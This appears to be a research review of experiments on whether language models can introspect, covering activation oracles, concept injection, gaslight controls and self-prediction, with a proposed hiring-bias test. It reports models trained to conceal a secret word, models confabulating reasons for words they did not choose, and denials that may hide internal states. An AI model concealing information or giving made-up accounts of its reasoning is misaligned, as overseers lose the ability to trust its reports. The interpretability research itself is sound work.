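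Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, accept that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate but dispute one of the negative results. Jakkli and colleagues had found that an oracle could barely tell whether a user's opinion had influenced an answer. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, which hides differences in how strongly they lean towards "Yes". On a similar task, accuracy was 0.50 but the AUC was 0.83. That tendency doesn't fully explain the earlier result, which was also an AUC (0.60). The two teams used different tasks, and the AUC of 0.83 could partly reflect clues in the text of the reasoning.

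Bauer and colleagues trained a new version of the oracle on questions chosen to be hard to answer from the text. It gives more specific answers and invents fewer details, but they describe the gain in capability as marginal.

A copy of the target may also make a poor oracle when the target has learned to conceal something. *When activation oracles learn not to read* found that oracles trained on top of a Taboo model rarely recovered that model's own secret word, even though copies had an advantage in describing features. Training that stops a model from stating a word may also stop an oracle made from that model from stating it.

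### Checking by agreement and by planting a state

When no answer key exists, Bauer and colleagues suggest asking the oracle the same question several times and keeping only answers on which most samples agree. On the Taboo task, 46.6% of unfiltered answers were correct. Requiring at least eight of ten samples to agree kept 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were correct.

Filtering by agreement removes random errors but not consistent ones. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the results of sums, it kept answering 10 or 12, even when the right answer was −8,369. An agreement filter could pass such answers. The 94.3% accuracy could also be measured only because the Taboo words provided known correct answers, and the same threshold might give a much lower accuracy on questions about real models.

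Researchers can check an oracle's answers by adding a known state to the activations. Jakkli and colleagues steered a model with a vector for pirates and gradually increased its strength. At a low strength, the model's text was almost unchanged. The oracle detected the shift, but a language model that read the text did not. Text inversion is an unlikely explanation because the text contained no sign of pirates. The test used a single concept, so it shows that an oracle can sometimes detect information that is not in the surrounding text, but not how often it does.

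## Models asked whether a concept was inserted into their activations

Jakkli and colleagues planted a known state in a model, a vector for pirates, and asked a separate oracle about it. Researchers can also ask the model itself. One weakness of most tests of self-reports is that an outsider can work out the right answer by reading the prompt, which contains the cue, or the training data, which contains the preference. Adding a vector to the activations leaves the prompt unchanged, so an outsider who has only the prompt can only guess.

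### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested nine Claude models this way. (The paper first appeared in October 2025.) He calls the method concept injection, and it is a form of steering. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activation just before the model's answer to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words:

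v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

He then told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On injection trials he added a multiple of the vector to the residual stream at one layer, starting just before the question and continuing while the model answered. On control trials he added nothing.

A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. The order matters because steered models tend to talk about the injected concept, and a model could notice this by reading its own answer. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, described its state as its "typical amphitheaters", and only then noticed that something was odd.

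Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which for Opus 4.1 was about two thirds of the way through the model. Neither reported an injection in 100 control trials, although an actual false-alarm rate of 2% or 3% could produce that result. A "yes" is therefore good evidence of an injection in this experiment. If half of all trials contain an injection, and the model reports a fifth of those and raises no false alarms, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%.

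Lindsey tested whether injection simply makes a model more likely to answer "yes" by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no". He found no increase in "yes" answers. He also tested whether a model reports an injection as an excuse to talk about the concept. He told Opus 4.1 to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and it still detected 18% of injections. Random vectors worked less well, leading to a reported injection in only 9 of 100 trials even at a much greater strength than the concept vectors needed.

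Explaining the set-up seems to have helped a great deal. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers hinted at the right concept. He also warns that the models often added details about what an injected thought felt like, which he could not check with this experiment.

### Whether the model meant to write a word

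Lindsey also asked the model about its intentions, which is closer to an ordinary question about motives. He showed it a sentence and asked which word came to mind, then replaced its answer with an unrelated word such as "bread" and asked whether it had meant to write that. Claude normally answered that it was an accident. Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept the word as intended if he had injected the vector for "bread" while it read the sentence. Injecting a vector for some other word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting the "bread" vector after the replaced answer.

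So when Opus 4.1 judged whether it had meant the word, it drew on activations from before the word rather than only rereading the text. But it also invented a plausible reason why bread had come to mind.

Injection worked best here at a layer just over halfway through the model, and had no effect at the layer that worked best for detecting thoughts. Lindsey concludes that models have several narrow mechanisms for such reports, not one general ability to examine themselves.

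### Detection without identification

Lindsey's measure combines noticing an injection with naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, measured these separately when they replicated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. The table gives rates for coherent answers at the best layer for each measure.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the right concept | False alarms | Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" |
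|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 | 74.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 | 21.3% |

Both models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should often have been near misses, such as "lake" for "river". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. In their view, a model names the right concept only because the vector is still pushing it to talk about that concept.

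Two further results support this. When the vector was added only up to the end of the prompt, Qwen detected injections about as often as before, but it mentioned the right concept much less often at the middle and later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. That is what one would expect if steering takes time to overcome a default guess.

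The wrong guesses are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers told their automated grader to be extremely lenient. The grader may have counted some near misses as correct, which would leave mostly unrelated words among the wrong guesses.

The detection rates may also be too high. At one setting where detection seemed genuine, Qwen reported in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so a tendency to answer yes to strange questions does not fully explain those reports. At many other layers, though, the models reported injections in another model as often as in themselves.

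Lederman and Mahowald compare their result with Nisbett and Wilson's influential 1977 account of human introspection, which holds that people can notice that something has happened in their minds but make up its content or cause afterwards. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. The shoppers resemble the model judges that prefer an answer because of its position and justify the choice by its content.

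### A signal that fades in the last layers

A model may also detect an injection and still answer "no". Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, studied this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. They injected a concept vector while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then removed it before asking about the injection. The text of the conversation was the same in every trial. The only traces of the injection were in the key-value cache, where a transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that later tokens can attend to them.

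They then measured the probability of "yes" as the next word, averaged over nine concepts:

| Background text in the prompt | No injection | Injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| An explanation of how a transformer could access its earlier states, with the abstract of Lindsey's paper | 0.8% | 39.9% |

The explanation hardly raised the probability of "yes" when there was no injection, so it did not just persuade the model to agree. Unrelated texts of about the same length affected the model's answers to this question much less than the explanation did.

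The team used the logit lens to find where the signal was lost. This method applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers, as if the model had to answer at that point. The difference between trials with and without an injection appeared around layer 48 and was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%. The difference then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar late drop in both of their models when the models answered "no".

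Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also had the model pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine. They measured how much the choice b reveals about the true concept a by their mutual information:

I = sum over a and b of p(a, b) × log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

The mutual information between the concepts and the choices is 0 bits if they are unrelated, and log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits, if every choice is right. It was 1.05 bits with the explanation in the prompt. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, about as much information as narrowing nine options down to three. With that prompt, a reading two layers before the end identified "programming" almost every time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

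This seems to conflict with the claim that models detect injections without detecting their content. Lederman and Mahowald reply that traces of a concept can persist in a model and affect its choice from a list without the model recognising them as injected. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and report that mutual information was highest with prompts where detection was no better than chance.

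Accuracy depends on the prompt in ways that are hard to explain, so results from one prompt are a poor guide to what a model can report. A vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient, combined with meaningless filler text, gave a balanced accuracy of 84% (guessing gives 50%), compared with 70% for the direct question with the explanation. However, the vague question is easier to answer without introspection, because a concept the model is inclined to talk about is salient even if the model has not detected an intervention. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanation lowered accuracy on the direct question from 75% to 38%.

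### The circuit behind detection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that detect an injected concept, mainly in Gemma-3-27B. They describe a two-stage circuit. Features in the layers soon after the injection respond to disturbances in many directions, and more strongly to larger disturbances. These features suppress "gate" features in later layers, which otherwise promote the answer "no". Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers.

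A simpler explanation is that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction u that makes the model answer "yes". The team tested this by injecting the difference between two concepts, A − B, and then its opposite, B − A. Since

(A − B)·u = −(B − A)·u

at most one of the two could push the model towards "yes" along u. But when both concepts were ones that the model usually detected on their own, both differences triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. A single direction therefore cannot be the whole explanation, though the team found that one direction does account for a substantial part of the variation.

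Whether a model can report an inserted concept also depends on the concept. Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In Gemma, concepts' positions along the average direction separating detected from undetected concepts correlated at 0.61 with how readily the model could verbalise them.

Training also affects how accurately models report injections. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma reported injections in about 40% of trials, whether or not a concept had been injected. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published its intermediate versions, false alarms fell to about zero only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suggest that training teaches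 models to deny having thoughts, which would also make them deny injections they have detected. This might explain the fading signal in Qwen, but nobody has tested whether the same features are responsible.

### The objection that models detect only irregularity

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. The first is privileged access, which concept injection satisfies by design. The second is second-order computation, meaning the report must come from a state that represents something about another state, such as "my normal processing was disturbed". For example, if an injection lengthens an activation vector from 10 to 14, a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the length exceeds 12. The rule's reports would be accurate and depend on the internal state, but they wouldn't meet the second condition because the rule doesn't represent that state as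 its own.

Lindsey's definition contains a similar requirement. He asks that a report be accurate, that it depend causally on the state it describes, that this influence not pass through the model's own output, and that the model represent the state internally before describing it. He acknowledges that he did not directly demonstrate this internal representation. Singh and colleagues object to what readers may infer from terms like "introspective awareness", but they do not attribute the strong notion of introspection to Lindsey.

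In Lindsey's experiment, something was unusual on exactly the trials where a thought was injected. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition. They injected nothing, but began the prompt with many sentences telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept. A model that detects injections should respond as it does on control trials, while one that detects anything unusual should report an injection. The researchers used open models because Claude's activations are not available outside Anthropic. The table shows how often three of these models reported an injected thought.

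| Model | Answer options | Nothing changed | Vector injected | Only the prompt changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Injection, nothing | 0.0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Injection, nothing | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Injection, prompt, nothing | 11.7% | 40.2% | 17.3% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when only the prompt had changed as when a concept had been injected, so its answers to this question are not a specific sign of altered activations. When given two options, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B also often reported injections in the gaslight trials.

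The two-option question arguably has no good answer for a gaslight trial. A prompt telling a model to be obsessed with olives has in some sense put a thought into it, so "injection" may be the closest description available. Adding a third option, for a manipulated prompt, fixes this problem. With that option, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance under the wording used for the main results, and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

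The last row of the table uses a different wording of the three-option question, and its results are less clear-cut. Llama-3.1-70B reported an injection more than twice as often after a real injection as after a changed prompt, so its answers depended partly on which had occurred. But it also reported a changed prompt more often after a real injection (37.6%) than after a changed prompt (27.7%). It seems to have mostly detected that something had happened, without distinguishing well between an injection and a changed prompt.

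Another reply is that a system can know its own state without knowing where the state came from. A person with a tune in their head can report the tune without remembering whether they heard it on the radio. Singh and colleagues accept this point, writing that a genuine monitor could be unaware of the source of its states. Failing their three-option test therefore doesn't show that a model cannot introspect, and they don't claim that it does. They also write that a model could pass the test without second-order computation.

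The choice of layer may also have made the test harder. For each model, Singh and colleagues tried many layers and reported the one where it detected injections most accurately, which was always between layers 2 and 8. Adding a vector at layer 2 of an 80-layer model is much like changing the input, so it is unsurprising that the model confused the two. Lindsey's best results came from much deeper in the network, as did those of Macar and colleagues. A gaslight test at those depths, with their prompts, would be a better test of the original claim.

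There is some evidence that Claude can separate an injected concept from its input. Lindsey injected a concept into the models' activations at the words of an unrelated sentence, and all nine models could both name the concept and copy the sentence exactly, well above chance. He does not find this very surprising, because different attention heads could retrieve the two kinds of information.

These replies weaken the negative result but don't provide evidence of second-order computation. The circuit that Macar and colleagues found is also inconclusive, because a general irregularity detector would need the same kind of features, ones that respond to many kinds of disturbance and switch off a default "no". Singh and colleagues suggest looking for a feature that also responds to other kinds of abnormal processing, that the model uses for other purposes, such as hedging its answers, and that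 tracks the intervention itself and not just a side effect, such as a longer vector.

### Labels that the input gives away

Singh and colleagues also question a set of experiments in which models predict labels computed from their own activations. In one version, Ji-An and co-authors (2025) give a model sentences about everyday behaviour, such as a parent telling a baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". They project the model's activations onto a direction, use the results to sort the sentences into two groups, and show the model up to several hundred labelled examples. The model then has to label new sentences. Since the labels come from the model's activations, success might seem to require access to those activations.

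But one direction came from a probe for ethical violations, so a model could get most labels right by judging whether the behaviour was wrong. When Singh and colleagues trained the probe on randomly shuffled labels, the resulting direction still existed in the activations but no longer had a meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the more common label. For directions from the main patterns of variation in the activations, a linear probe on the input embeddings (the vectors the model looks up before its first layer) did as well as the model or better.

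They found the same in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and co-authors (2026), in which models predicted how strongly their activations favoured a known fact or a contradicting false claim in the prompt. Llama-3-70B was right 46% of the time for the fact and 54% for the false claim. A probe given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 55%. The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 450 examples while the model was given 30, but it still shows that much of the answer was available from the input.

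If a probe can match the model's result without using the model's activations, the result is no evidence that the model used them, though it may have.

### Self-prediction and outside prediction

Another approach is to compare a model with an outside predictor directly. Binder and co-authors (2024) fine-tuned a model A to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical questions, and fine-tuned another model B on A's behaviour to make the same predictions. The quantity of interest is

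advantage = accuracy of A about A − accuracy of B about A

They found a positive advantage and took it as a sign of privileged access. But as Singh and colleagues explain, A could succeed by simulation. When asked whether its answer would be an even number, A can silently compute the answer and check. The trained copy of Qwen may have done much the same when it predicted Qwen's answers without a hint. Simulation gives A an advantage over B even if A has no representation of its own processing.

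Song and co-authors (2025) give a more general explanation. Models are better at predicting models that are more similar to them, and every model is most similar to itself. According to Lindsey, they found no further benefit from being the same model after accounting for this similarity. They propose a stricter standard, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of compute or less. The embedding probes show how demanding this standard is, because they take far less compute than running the model.

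Lindsey prefers to call such predictions self-modelling and to reserve "introspection" for access to internal states. Self-modelling might be enough to reveal a skew. If a lender's model correctly predicts that it would have rejected the same application under another name, it has reported the effect of the name, even if it cannot observe how it reached its first decision.

### Why a standing skew is harder to report

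Injection experiments are evidence against the strong claim that a model has no access to its earlier processing when it explains itself. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment, a state that left no trace in the text changed what the model reported about itself. The experiment also showed that a denial can be misleading, because Qwen's output was "no" while its middle layers favoured "yes". If Claude denies that an applicant's race affected a decision, the denial may partly reflect how it learned to answer questions about itself.

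But a model that can detect an injected concept may still be unable to report a systematic skew. Detection seems to depend on the injected concept not fitting its context. When a model reads a résumé with the name Tamika Williams, any activations related to race are a normal result of reading the name, so a mechanism that detects irregularities would find nothing, even if those activations changed the decision. Researchers also choose the strength and layer of an injection to make detection as likely as possible, whereas a name may change the activations much less.

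To report a skew, a model would also have to recognise that a state changed its decision, not just that the state is present. The experiment with "bread" is the closest to this, and in it Opus 4.1 made up the explanation.

Researchers could test this by combining injection with the hiring experiments. They would give the model résumés with no sign of race and add a vector along the race direction to its activations, scaled to match the difference that names normally produce. After each decision, they would ask the model what had influenced it, then compare how often it mentioned race when the vector had changed the decision and when it had not. A higher rate when the decision had changed would be evidence that the model can report the influence itself. If the rates were equal, the model would be reporting at most that the concept was present.
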